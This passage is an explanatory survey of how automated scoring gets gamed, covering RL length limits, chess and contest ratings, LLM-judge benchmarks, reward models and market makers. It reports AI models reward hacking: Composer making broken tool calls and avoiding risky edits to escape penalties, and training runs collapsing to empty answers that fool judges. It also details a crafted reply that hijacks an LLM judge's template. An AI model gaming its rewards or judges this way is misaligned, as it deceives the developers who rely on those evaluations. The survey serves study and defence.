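The differences in mathematics are small, and a gap of 1.2 points on AIME 2024 could be chance, since sampling alone gives a score a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The gap of about 3 points on the newer coding test is harder to attribute to chance. The proposed explanation is that the penalty makes answers more concise, so more of them fit within the limit. But the penalized model also did better when the limit was doubled, contrary to the DeepCoder model team's claim that ignoring truncated answers prepares a model for longer limits.

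*Part I* (2025), which tested common training techniques on Qwen3-8B-Base, found a similar pattern. Ignoring overlong answers helped substantially at a limit of 8,000 tokens, but at 20,000 it led to longer answers than ordinary training did. Many answers cut off by a tight limit are probably sound attempts, so penalizing them adds noise, while more of those that exceed a generous limit are likely to be rambling or repetitive and usually deserve the penalty.

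Ignoring truncated answers is not always safe, even with a short limit. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, trained coding models with a default limit of 8,000 tokens. When they ignored all truncated answers, performance rose quickly and then fell, while answer lengths approached the limit. A selective rule was more stable and gave higher final performance than ignoring all truncated answers or none. It ignores only a random share of the truncated answers that are not already wrong and whose last 128 tokens do not repeat the 128 before them.

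Ignoring a random 30% of the qualifying answers did not stop answers from growing, and length grew about as fast as when the program ignored every truncated answer. In the planted-error experiments, by contrast, models did not exploit a keyword that worked only half the time. Part of the growth may be unrelated to the scoring gap, since Li and colleagues found that Qwen3 models generally write longer answers as training proceeds. The experiment in which Nohara and colleagues trained on only the shortest answers points the other way, because length grew even more on questions not used in training.

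One safeguard can let a model escape a penalty imposed by another. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* gives settings for reproducing DAPO that limit answers to 20,480 tokens. A penalty rises gradually over the last 4,096 tokens, reaching 1 point at the limit, but the settings also ignore truncated answers. An answer that finishes at 20,000 tokens would lose 0.88 points, while one cut off at the limit would escape the penalty. No experiment shows a model exploiting this combination, and the gradual penalty still discourages the model from approaching the limit.

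The same index describes a length-based reward that penalizes longer wrong answers less, to encourage a model to keep exploring. Models exploited this by writing repetitive text, so the recipe adds a separate penalty of up to 1 point for repeated three-token sequences.

### Broken tool calls and avoided edits

The clearest documented case of a model exploiting missing training data is Composer, the coding model in the code editor Cursor, which is trained partly on how users respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the training program originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward for failing.

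Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 1, and the model succeeds on 10% of tasks of a certain kind. Trying then earns −0.8 points on average, while a broken call earns 0. If training updates directly on these rewards, the model becomes less likely to try such tasks and more likely to do something else, including making broken calls. This would happen even if the model never reasoned about the filter. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick, but these updates alone could explain the behaviour equally well. They fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

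They also describe a subtler case in which part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so code it didn't write couldn't be penalized. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward never penalized asking too many, so the rate of editing would have kept falling sharply if the company hadn't noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

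### Volatility and planned losses

Rating systems for games have a further problem with limited evidence, because old results become a poor guide as players improve or decline. In the Elo system, best known from chess, a player's rating changes after each game by *K*(*s* − *e*), where *s* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *e* is the chance of winning predicted from the two ratings. A large *K* makes ratings follow real changes in skill quickly, but it also magnifies the effect of luck.

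Glicko-2, Mark Glickman's successor to Elo, adjusts the size of rating changes for each player. It tracks the uncertainty φ in a player's rating and a *volatility* σ, which rises when results are more erratic than predicted. Before processing new results, it replaces φ² with φ² + σ², and the rating change is roughly proportional to that sum. If a player has an uncertainty of 50 points and a volatility of 10, a win against an equal opponent with a well-established rating adds about 7 points. If the volatility is 100, an extreme value, the same win adds about 33.

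The programming contest site Topcoder also gives erratic players larger rating updates. Ebtekar and Liu (2021) explain in *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* how players can exploit this. A player deliberately does badly in some contests, which lowers their rating but raises their volatility. Once their volatility is high enough, they compete honestly, and the larger gains more than make up for the earlier losses.

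Suppose a player performs at a level of 3,800 but has a rating of 3,000. If each honest contest closes 2% of the gap, the rating after 60 contests is 3,562. Now suppose the player instead alternates good and bad results for the first 45 contests, which lowers the rating to 2,900 but raises the share of the gap closed per contest to 15%. Playing the last 15 contests honestly then brings the rating to 3,721.

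Ebtekar also simulated the strategy with real results, in a post on the contest site Codeforces under the name EbTech. The simulation applied Topcoder's rating formula to the Codeforces record, up to 2015, of a top programmer known as tourist. His actual results would have given him a rating of 3284. In the alternative version, he competed normally for 45 rounds, then came last on purpose in the next 45 whenever his rating was above 2975. After 15 more normal rounds, he finished at 3807, which was 523 points higher than with his actual results.

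The simulation shows that the formula allows a large gain, but not that players often achieve one. The strategy probably works best for a top contestant whose results are usually above his rating. If a rating is already accurate, a higher volatility enlarges losses as much as gains. One reader made this objection about the chess site Lichess, which uses Glicko-2. The reader argued that stronger opponents would stop a player from rising much above their normal rating, so the strategy would only produce larger fluctuations. A player could still benefit by stopping at a high point, but would not have to lose on purpose to do so.

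Players did exploit volatility in the mobile game Pokémon GO. Bodwin and Zhang (2022), in *Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems*, describe the method.

1. The player loses many games, until the game offers only much weaker opponents.
2. Against these opponents the player can win or lose at will, and alternates the two. This raises the volatility while the rating stays about the same.
3. The player then wins a few games, and the rating rises far above its original value.

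Bodwin and Zhang say the game uses a version of Glicko-2, while EbTech says only that the game's rankings seem to be based on it. Neither account measures how many players used the method or how much they gained.

### A rating system in which losing never helps

Ebtekar and Liu designed their own system, Elo-MMR, to remove this incentive. It first estimates how well each player performed in a contest from the ratings of the players they beat and lost to. It then combines that estimate with the player's earlier performances to get a new rating.

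They prove that a better placing in any past contest can never lower a player's current rating. The proof has three steps. Turning a loss into a win always raises the player's estimated performance in that contest. A higher past performance always raises the current rating, because the weight given to each contest does not depend on how well the player did in it. A higher rating after one contest also raises the estimated performance in the next, so the benefit carries forward. In Topcoder's formula and Glicko-2, by contrast, a bad result can increase the weight of later results.

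Elo-MMR still makes larger changes for erratic players. Each past performance pulls the rating towards itself, but the pull levels off with distance. In a simplified version, the rating *x* solves

$$\sum_k \tanh\!\left(\frac{x - p_k}{200}\right) = 0,$$

where *p*ₖ is the performance in contest *k*, and tanh is a function that flattens out at −1 and 1. The table shows three players after a new performance of 1900.

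| Earlier performances | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|
| 1500, 1500, 1500, 1500 | 1500 | 1548 |
| 1100, 1100, 1900, 1900 | 1500 | 1740 |
| 1500, 1500, 1900, 1900 | 1700 | 1767 |

The consistent player gains 48 points and the erratic one 240, because performances far from the current rating pull back on it only slightly harder as it moves away. If the erratic player lost the first two contests on purpose and could have performed at 1500, the third row shows the result of honest play. Compared with that result, the erratic player gets a larger increase but ends 27 points lower.

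The guarantee does not seem to reduce accuracy. Elo-MMR predicted results at least as well as existing systems, and more accurately than Codeforces's own system on that site's data. Codeforces's system also gives players no reason to lose, according to Ebtekar and Liu, but it doesn't limit how far one contest can move a rating. Topcoder's system has such a limit but rewards deliberate losses.

The theorem holds fixed which contests each player enters, the other players' ratings, and how those players rank against one another. It therefore does not cover a player who skips a contest after sleeping badly, returns under a new name or arranges for friends to lose. Skipping is especially easy to exploit, because Elo-MMR raises the uncertainty around a player's rating over time but leaves the rating unchanged. A player can stop competing at a peak rating and keep it, which is another case of the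 withholding problem.

### Choosing opponents

Many game sites let players pick an opponent or leave a match after seeing the opponent's rating. Bodwin and Zhang asked whether a rating system can make this choice irrelevant. They call a system *opponent indifferent* if a player's expected gain doesn't depend on the opponent's rating, as long as that rating is correct.

Elo fails this test. A player with current rating *x* and true strength *x*\* who faces an opponent rated *y* can expect to gain *K* times the difference between their real and predicted chances of winning. The difference is largest when *y* is halfway between *x* and *x*\*. Suppose a player rated 1500 plays at 1700 on good days and 1300 on bad ones, with *K* = 20.

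| Opponent's rating | Good day (1700) | Bad day (1300) |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | +5.2 | −5.2 |
| 1600 | +5.6 | −4.2 |
| 1900 | +3.0 | −1.2 |

A player who always faces opponents rated 1500 gains no points on average. One who chooses opponents rated 1600 on good days and 1900 on bad days gains about 2.2 points per game. The gain shrinks as the player's rating rises, but the rating settles above the player's average strength. Unlike volatility farming, this strategy requires no deliberate losses, and Bodwin and Zhang think it is much more common.

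Full opponent indifference is provably incompatible with an unlimited ladder of skill, in which each player beats the next one down with at least some fixed probability above 50%. Indifference requires the chance of winning to be 50% plus the difference between two numbers, one for each player. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the differences add up, and A must beat C 100% of the time. If C also beat a fourth player 75% of the time, A would have to beat that player 125% of the time, so this ladder can have only three levels, far fewer than chess has.

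A weaker condition avoids the problem by requiring a player to be indifferent only among reasonably well-matched opponents. Bodwin and Zhang show that a system meets it if, within that range, *K* is constant and the chance of winning has this additive form. The chess statistician Jeff Sonas had already proposed such a system in 2002, for its accuracy. In his system, the chance of winning rises linearly with the rating difference, up to 400 points. If each 100 points of difference adds 10 percentage points, the player in the example gains 4 points on a good day and loses 4 on a bad one against any opponent within the range.

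Sonas found that the straight line matched results among highly rated chess players as well as Elo's curve did, but in 2011 he found that Elo's curve fit better when he included weaker players. Bodwin and Zhang's results cover only systems that keep a single number per player and don't otherwise use past games, so they do not apply to Glicko-2 or Elo-MMR.

Some designers try to make strategic play harder by keeping some of a rating system's parameters secret, as in URS. Bodwin and Zhang object that players then cannot predict how a result will change their ratings, which makes it harder for them to notice a wrongly recorded game or a bug.

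## Length corrections and fixed reference answers in automatic judging

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors vote for the better of two anonymous language model answers, and the site turns the votes into Elo ratings. But it can take weeks or months to collect enough votes on a new model, so developers often use another model as the judge. To keep results comparable, they compare every new model with the same reference model.

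AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, consists of 805 instructions, each with a stored reference answer written by GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, reads the instruction, the tested model's answer and the reference answer, with the two answers in random order. It then gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024). The average of these probabilities is the model's *win rate*. The reference model scores 50% against itself.

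### Why judges favour long answers

A longer answer usually contains more information, and few instructions specify a length. A request for information about a tennis player could call for three sentences or three pages. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports a comparison in which human annotators preferred the longer of two answers 64% of the time, GPT-4 68% and Llama-3-70B 78%.

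AlpacaEval's designers did not correct for length at first because people, like the automatic judge, tended to prefer longer answers. But a developer can change the length of a model's answers without changing anything else. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%.

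### The length-controlled score

The correction estimates what the win rate would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the reference answers. It starts with a regression that predicts the probability that the judge prefers model *m*'s answer to instruction *x* over the answer of the reference model *b*:

$$q = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

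The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The θ terms represent the general strength of the two models. In the middle term, ℓ is the length of an answer and *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences. The coefficient φ measures how much length matters, and tanh, as in Elo-MMR, limits the effect of extreme differences. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder for the reference model than others.

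After fitting the regression to the judge's verdicts, the program sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions over all instructions. For example, a model might have a strength term of −0.5 and a length coefficient φ of 1, with answers one standard deviation longer than the reference answers. If we ignore the instruction term, the model's predicted win rate is σ(−0.5 + 0.76) = 56% with the length term and σ(−0.5) = 38% without it.

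The correction reduced the effect of asking for detail or brevity. GPT-4 Turbo's score now ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the reference answers, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places in the ranking. Several open models trained on preference data fell eight places. This fits the suspicion that they had exploited the bias, although training can lengthen answers for other reasons, such as GRPO's division by length.

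The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, but with only 38 models, the improvement could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

### The truncation attack

Dubois and colleagues then tried to cheat their own correction. They took GPT-4's answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the reference answer and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, as expected for mostly useless answers, but the corrected win rate was 25.9%.

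In a simplified case, a cheater cuts 95 of 100 answers short, and the judge prefers each of these with a probability of 1%. The other five are as long as the reference answers, and the judge prefers each with a probability of 90%. The uncorrected win rate is 5.5%. If the reference answers are all equally long, the tanh term is about −1 for the cut answers and 0 for the others. The regression fits both groups perfectly with a strength of 2.2 and a φ of 6.8, because σ(2.2) = 90% and σ(2.2 − 6.8) = 1%. Setting the length term to zero then gives a corrected win rate of 90% for all 100 answers.

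The correction assumes that an answer's length is unrelated to how good the full answer would have been. The cheater breaks this assumption by shortening only the poor answers. Every defeat then involves a short answer, so the regression attributes the defeats to length and the correction removes them. As with a default score for missing data, the cheater can withhold a poor answer, here by cutting it short, and the program fills the gap with an estimate based on the answers the cheater chose to show.

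As a second safeguard, Dubois and colleagues added a *regularization* term to the regression, which penalizes large values of φ. The regression then attributes as much as possible to the model's strength and only the remainder to length. This lowered the attacked score from 25.9% to 12.2%, still 8.5 points above the uncorrected win rate.

The simplified case also shows why the exploit remained possible. If regularization holds φ at 3, the best-fitting strength is about −0.3 and the corrected win rate falls from 90% to 42%. Only a φ of 0 brings it back to 5.5%, which removes the length correction entirely. An honest model with short answers gets proper credit only if φ is above zero, and the attack uses the same coefficient. Dubois and colleagues chose a weak regularization that made no noticeable difference to honest models.

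They also tested two other corrections. A *length-balanced* win rate averages the results separately for answers longer and shorter than the reference, then weights the two averages equally. A *length-normalized* win rate divides the ordinary win rate by a function of the average length difference.

| Score | Gain from the truncation attack (points) | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation when asked for detail or brevity |
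|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.0 | 0.94 | 26% |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 0.96 | 15% |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 0.98 | 10% |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 0.95 | 15% |

All three corrections introduced a weakness that the uncorrected score did not have. The length-balanced score is the most vulnerable because a tiny group of answers can determine half of it. If 800 cut answers all lose and the five longer ones win 80% of the time, the score is 40%.

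The attack exposes a fault in the formula, but it would not have been a good way to climb the leaderboard. The GPT-4 versions on it had corrected scores of at least 30.2% with their answers intact, higher than even the 25.9% that the attack reached without regularization. A weaker model with a few excellent answers might have had more to gain.

### Choosing the best length

A developer can also gain from the correction without damaging any answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey word limits. Changing only the limit moved the model's length-controlled score between 23% and 29%. At the best setting, it matched Mistral Medium, a commercial model. Some of that range may reflect real differences in quality, because a very short answer can leave out things a reader needs. But a developer could try several limits and report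 only the best result.

A proposed alternative to correcting scores for length is to state a word limit in each instruction. Three strong models answer the instruction, and the shortest answer serves as the reference and sets the limit. Any longer answer loses automatically. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49.3% of the instructions. A judge may still favour answers that use the whole allowance, and scores depend on how well a model follows word limits as well as on the quality of its answers.

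### One reply to every question

Zheng and colleagues tested how high a *null model*, which gives the same reply to every instruction, could score. They first tried replies containing self-praise or a request for a high rating, which had win rates below 1% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. A reply designed around the judging format scored 76.8% on the length-controlled AlpacaEval, and an improved version scored 86.5%. The best verified model at the time scored 57.5%.

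The judge receives one continuous text, built from a fixed template with headings, an instruction, two labelled slots for the answers and a request to name the better one. The null model's reply imitates this template. It appears to end its own slot, dismisses the preceding text, and adds a fake instruction to output nothing, followed by fake empty answers. A judge that misreads where the reply begins and ends will evaluate this fake comparison instead of the real one.

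AlpacaEval randomizes the order of the two answers because judges often favour one position. This did not stop the attack, because Zheng and colleagues designed a single reply to work in both positions. When the reply comes second, it makes the prompt appear to contain two identical empty answers. GPT-4 Turbo tends to choose the first of two identical answers, and the reply gives that one the null model's label. When the reply comes first, the real reference answer appears after a fake instruction to output nothing, so the reference answer seems to disobey it.

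Zheng and colleagues raised the score from 76.8% to 86.5% by putting a string of tokens in front of the reply and changing the string one token at a time, keeping the changes that made the judge favour the reply more. They used ten instructions from a different public dataset, so keeping a benchmark's own instructions secret would not have prevented the attack.

The length correction raised the scores of the null model's two versions by about 17 and 10 points, from 59.5% and 76.9%. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the shortness of the replies. The correction compensated for that shortness even though it reflected a lack of content.

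Rewriting the judge's prompt gave little protection. Zheng and colleagues had ChatGPT write four paraphrases of the template, optimized the reply against them, and tested it on the official wording as if that were secret. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, the reply scored 92.1%, compared with 95.4% when they optimized against the official wording. They did not repeat this test with GPT-4 Turbo. A filter for improbable text also failed. They set its threshold just high enough to pass all the reference answers, and the reply that had scored 76.8% passed too.

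More capable judges were no harder to exploit. Before any token search, the reply that scored 76.8% with GPT-4 Turbo scored only 2.9% with Llama-3-8B and 0.4% with Llama-3-70B, perhaps because the Llama models are worse at following instructions, including fake ones. After a longer search, it scored about 95% with both Llama models.

Anyone who read the null model's replies would notice the fraud immediately. It would be harder to notice if the cheater appended the same text to ordinary answers, a method that also worked in tests with open judges. The judges tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be better at separating an answer from the text around it.

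### Judges as a source of reward

A person had to design the null model's reply, but training can find stock replies on its own. In reinforcement learning, a judge typically receives a question, the correct reference answer and the model's solution, and decides whether the final answers match. The judge can handle differences in wording that a fixed rule cannot. But training also exposes the judge to thousands of attempts, and although the model can't learn to exploit random errors, it can learn to repeat whatever reliably fools the judge.

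Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered through a failed training run that a judge model can accept answers containing no solution (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*). They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the divergence from the reference model surged despite a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. On 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of the trained model's outputs consisted only of the words "Thought Process:". Most of the rest were similar openings, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge rated about 90% of these outputs correct.

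A range of judges then graded ten contentless replies on five sets of questions. The replies included a blank space, a colon, "Solution" and "Thought process:". Since none contains an answer, every acceptance is a false positive.

| Judge | Average accepted (%) | Highest for one reply and dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
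| Omni-Judge | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1 | 2.9 |

When a judge supplies the reward, its highest acceptance rate for any one of the replies matters more than the average, because a model in training can earn reward with just one reply that works. General-Verifier, a model built specifically to check answers, rejected most of the replies but accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of one set of competition problems.

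Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare that solution with the reference answer, ignoring the reply. In support of this, removing the question from the judge's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on school mathematics problems from 87.6% to zero. On a set of open-ended reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and for such questions a judge often needs to see the question to tell whether two differently worded answers agree.

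Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts was unreliable. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### Runs that collapsed to empty answers

The failed run at Tencent was a single case. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) measured how often such collapses happen. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 500 competition mathematics problems, with Qwen3-30B as the judge, and repeated the run ten times. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000. Five of the ten runs collapsed, as did three of ten on school mathematics. In 88% of the false positives, the model had written nothing.

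Half the runs did not collapse, so chance plays a large part in whether a model finds the exploit. Capability also matters: in three runs with a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, the judge accepted between 96 and 191 wrong answers, below the threshold for a collapse. This model solved more problems, so empty answers offered it less benefit, but it still exploited the judge.

Li and colleagues also searched for short strings that make judges accept wrong answers. When such a string replaced the whole answer, at least one string worked on more than 90% of questions for 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and dataset. This is a worst case, and when they appended the strings to a complete but wrong solution, the average success rate was 58.1% for Omni-Judge, 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges.

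A judge that rarely accepts these strings in a test can still fail in training. General-Verifier accepted them on less than 4% of questions in every dataset, yet all five training runs that used it as the judge collapsed. The model being trained learned to write unfinished solutions without an answer, and General-Verifier generated the missing answer itself while scoring and then accepted it.

### Judges that resist, and the state of defences in 2026

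The most direct defence is to train the judge on examples of the exploit. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judges, called Master-RMs, accepted almost none of the ten replies, although the training data contained none of them. The smaller one still agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether it would stay reliable as a source of reward.

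Li and colleagues trained their own judge, Qwen3-30B, to reject the strings they had found, then repeated the ten runs on each dataset. None collapsed into false positives, and the average number of wrong answers accepted on the competition problems fell from 655 to 42. A few very bad runs inflate the first figure, so the medians that Gupta and Joshi report, 168 and 40, better represent a typical run. The training also generalized, since the judge rejected nearly all empty answers even though the strings it had learned to reject were not empty. In two of the ten runs on competition problems, the answers still shrank to fewer than 30 words, so training the judge did not prevent every kind of degeneration.

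Filtering the model's output before the judge sees it works only for some judges. Most of the strings that fooled Omni-Judge imitated the hidden markers that separate speakers in a chat. Removing strings with such markers and other telltale wording cut its false positive rate from 30.4% to 1.4%. The same filter lowered the original Qwen3-30B's rate only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary text also fools that judge. The word "Okay" followed by a comma fooled it on 85% of the competition problems.

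Another option is a *discriminative* verifier, which outputs a verdict directly instead of writing out an assessment. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that the usual generative verifiers were highly vulnerable to simple tricks, including empty symbols, and that larger ones were not immune. The discriminative verifier xVerify-3B-Ia resisted exploitation during training as well. It writes no reasoning for an answer to manipulate, which has been suggested as the reason but can't be sufficient, since Qwen3-30B also gave its verdict in the first token in the runs that collapsed. The way a verifier is trained probably matters more than the form of its output.

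As of September 2026, the evidence for all these defences was thin. Of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, only seven had tested a defence against learnable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. No defence had been shown to handle random, systematic and learnable errors together. Strings found by a new search still fooled hardened judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

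Panels of judges offer less protection than their size suggests, because the members make similar mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. In an experiment they describe, on tasks without a single correct answer, models exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Models trained with reasoning judges learned to produce outputs that also fooled the stronger "gold" judge the researchers used to check the results, and it rated them highly. These models reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark.

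## Market makers whose prices can be predicted

Traders exploited automated evaluators well before developers began training models against automated judges. In a market, the evaluator is often a market maker, which quotes a buying price and a higher selling price. Someone who wants to trade a rarely traded share or bet on an obscure event may find nobody to take the other side. The market maker takes it and normally earns the difference between its two prices, called the *spread*.

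A market maker also has to learn from the trades it accepts. If people keep buying, its price is probably too low, so it raises its quotes when a trader buys and lowers them when one sells. This protects it from better-informed traders. The rule has to be steady, because few people will trade with a market maker whose quotes vanish or jump for no reason. But traders can predict a steady rule, and some may then trade only to move the quotes.

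### The logarithmic rule

The best-understood rule comes from *prediction markets*, where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If a share costs 60 cents, the market puts the event's probability at about 60%. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, described an automated market maker for such shares. Its usual form has a cost function,

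$$C(q) = b \ln \sum_i e^{q_i/b},$$

where *q*ᵢ is the number of shares that traders hold in outcome *i*, and *b* is a number that the organizer chooses. A trader whose purchase changes the holdings from *q* to *q′* pays *C*(*q′*) − *C*(*q*). The price of a very small purchase is the slope of this function,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i/b}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/b}}.$$

The prices always add up to 1. Before anyone has traded, every *q*ᵢ is 0, so each of the *n* outcomes costs 1/*n*. This starting price is a default, like the rating given to a newcomer.

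A larger *b* makes the price steadier. With two outcomes, buying 20 shares of one moves its price from 50% to 55% if *b* is 100, and to 88% if *b* is 10. A larger *b* also increases the organizer's possible loss, which can be up to *b* ln *n*, or $69.30 for two outcomes at *b* = 100. If outcome *i* happens, the market maker pays out *q*ᵢ dollars and has collected *C*(*q*) − *b* ln *n*. Since *C*(*q*) is never less than *q*ᵢ, the loss cannot exceed *b* ln *n*, no matter how many people trade or how often.

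An organizer who thinks an event has an 80% chance can open the market at that price instead of at 50%. If trading eventually moves the price all the way to the true outcome, opening at 80% lowers the organizer's expected loss from $69.30 to $50.00 but raises the largest possible loss to $160.90.

### Paying for information

Suppose the price is 50%, *b* is 100, and a trader believes the true probability is 90%. Moving the price to 90% takes about 220 shares and costs $160.90. The trader makes a profit of $58.80 if the event happens and loses the whole $160.90 if it doesn't. The expected profit is 0.9 × 58.80 − 0.1 × 160.90 = $36.80.

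This is *b* times the KL divergence of the trader's belief from the current price. The divergence is 0.37, as in the earlier yes-or-no example. A KL penalty lowers a model's reward for such a move, but the market pays a trader for it. The organizer intends this, giving up some money to get a better forecast and paying more for a bigger correction.

Exaggerating doesn't help a trader who can trade only once. Moving the price to *r* instead of *p*, the probability the trader believes, lowers the expected profit by *b* times the divergence of *p* from *r*. If the trader in the example pushed the price to 99%, the expected profit would fall by $14.40, leaving $22.40.

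Traders also cannot make money from the market maker by pushing the price up and selling at the top. The cost function depends only on how many shares traders hold, so buying 100 shares in ten small steps costs the same as buying them all at once, and selling them back returns exactly what they cost. Hanson points out that traders as a group can take no more from the market maker than one person could by making the final forecast alone. A trader can therefore profit from a misleading trade only at the expense of other traders.

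### When bluffing pays

*Bluffing* means betting against one's own information to mislead later traders and then profiting from their mistakes. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, study when this is worthwhile under the logarithmic rule. They assume that traders care only about expected profit, that each has one piece of private evidence, called a *signal*, and that everyone knows how likely each combination of signals and outcomes is. Whether bluffing is worthwhile depends on how the signals relate to one another.

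In one kind of market, the truth is already fixed and each signal is separate evidence of it. The paper's example is a batch of products made from either good or bad materials. A product has a 1% chance of breaking in its first month if the materials are good and a 10% chance if they are bad. The signals are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the quality of the materials is known, learning whether one customer's product broke doesn't change the probability that another's will.

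Honest trading is an equilibrium in such markets, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it if the others trade honestly. It is also the only equilibrium of its type. Trading early is valuable because the signals partly duplicate one another, so a trader who delays or misleads gives up the more profitable move. Suppose both kinds of material are equally likely at first and *b* is 100. A customer whose product broke can move the price of "bad materials" from 50% to 91%, for an expected profit of $38.90. If a second customer's product also broke, that customer can move the price only from 91% to 99%, for an expected profit of $6.30.

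In the other kind of market, the signals are independent and together determine the outcome, as votes decide an election. Honest trading is then not an equilibrium. Chen, Reeves and colleagues gave a simple example in *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets* (2007). Alice and Bob each see one coin toss, and the market is about whether both coins came up heads. Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. With fair coins, the price starts at 25%. News of one head raises it to 50%, for an expected profit of $14.40. News of the other head is worth more, because it then raises the price to 100%, for a profit of $69.30.

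Suppose Alice has tails, so she knows the event is false. She can trade honestly, move the price to zero and earn $28.80. Or she can pretend to have heads and raise the price to 50%, which loses $40.50. If Bob has heads and believes her, he might raise the price to 99%. Alice then moves it to zero and collects $460.50. If Bob has tails, he moves the price to zero himself and she gets nothing more. Bob has heads half the time, so the bluff earns her $189.70 on average.

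The market maker pays out $28.80 in total whether Alice bluffs or not. The rest of her gain comes from Bob, who loses $391.20 when the bluff works. If he had moved the price to 100%, as his beliefs would justify, his loss and her gain would have been unlimited.

Bob would be more careful if he understood the game. The 2007 paper finds an equilibrium for a version in which Alice must either trade honestly or act as if she had heads. With fair coins, she plans to trade honestly two thirds of the time and act as if she had heads the other third, whatever she saw. When Bob has heads and Alice appears to have heads too, he raises the price only to 75%. When Alice has tails, she now earns an average of $28.80 from either plan, so bluffing no longer gives her an advantage. But the possibility of a bluff makes the price less informative, because it is only 75% after Bob's trade even when both coins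 are heads.

In the 2010 paper, Chen and colleagues propose reducing the payments for later trades as a remedy. In the example with a trusting Bob, the bluff stops being profitable once Alice's last trade counts for less than about 30% of its normal value. They prove that with such discounting, the price converges exponentially to the one that would reflect everyone's information. Without it, no equilibrium of the unlimited game with independent signals reveals all the information after a finite number of trades.

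A different subsidized design can encourage traders to withhold information instead. In a *dynamic parimutuel market*, holders of winning shares divide all the money wagered, so the value of a share depends on what later traders do. If the price opens at 50% and the second trader will be perfectly informed, a first trader who believes the probability is *p*, above 50%, should move the price only to *p*², or not trade if *p*² is below 50%. For example, a trader who believes the probability is 80% should move the price to 64%, and one who believes it is 70% should not trade.

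These results show which behavior the rules reward, but they don't measure how often people bluff. Real traders rarely know the probabilities of everyone else's signals. The 2010 paper reviews experiments and field studies of manipulation in prediction markets, but those markets had no automated market maker, and the results were mixed.

### The Timber Hill case

Two Norwegian day traders found a market maker they could exploit without misleading anyone else. Timber Hill, a unit of the American company Interactive Brokers, ran a program that quoted prices on the Oslo stock exchange throughout the day, including for three shares that few people traded. The two men did not know each other and discovered the weakness independently. Prosecutors counted 42 cases for one and 30 for the other, all of which took place between November 2007 and March 2008.

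According to *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), a judgment of Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett), the program's weakness was that it moved both its buying and selling prices after each trade, regardless of how many shares had changed hands or whether the trade had used up the whole quantity on offer. Buying a few shares therefore raised the quotes as reliably as buying many.

The traders usually began by buying a fairly large block of shares at the normal price. They then made several small purchases, each of which raised the quotes, and sold everything back at the higher price. They also did the reverse, starting with a large sale and buying the shares back after several small sales had lowered the quotes.

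Suppose the program buys at 99.50 kroner and sells at 100.50, and moves both quotes by 0.50 after every trade.

| Trade | Price per share | Program then buys at | Program then sells at |
|---|---|---|---|
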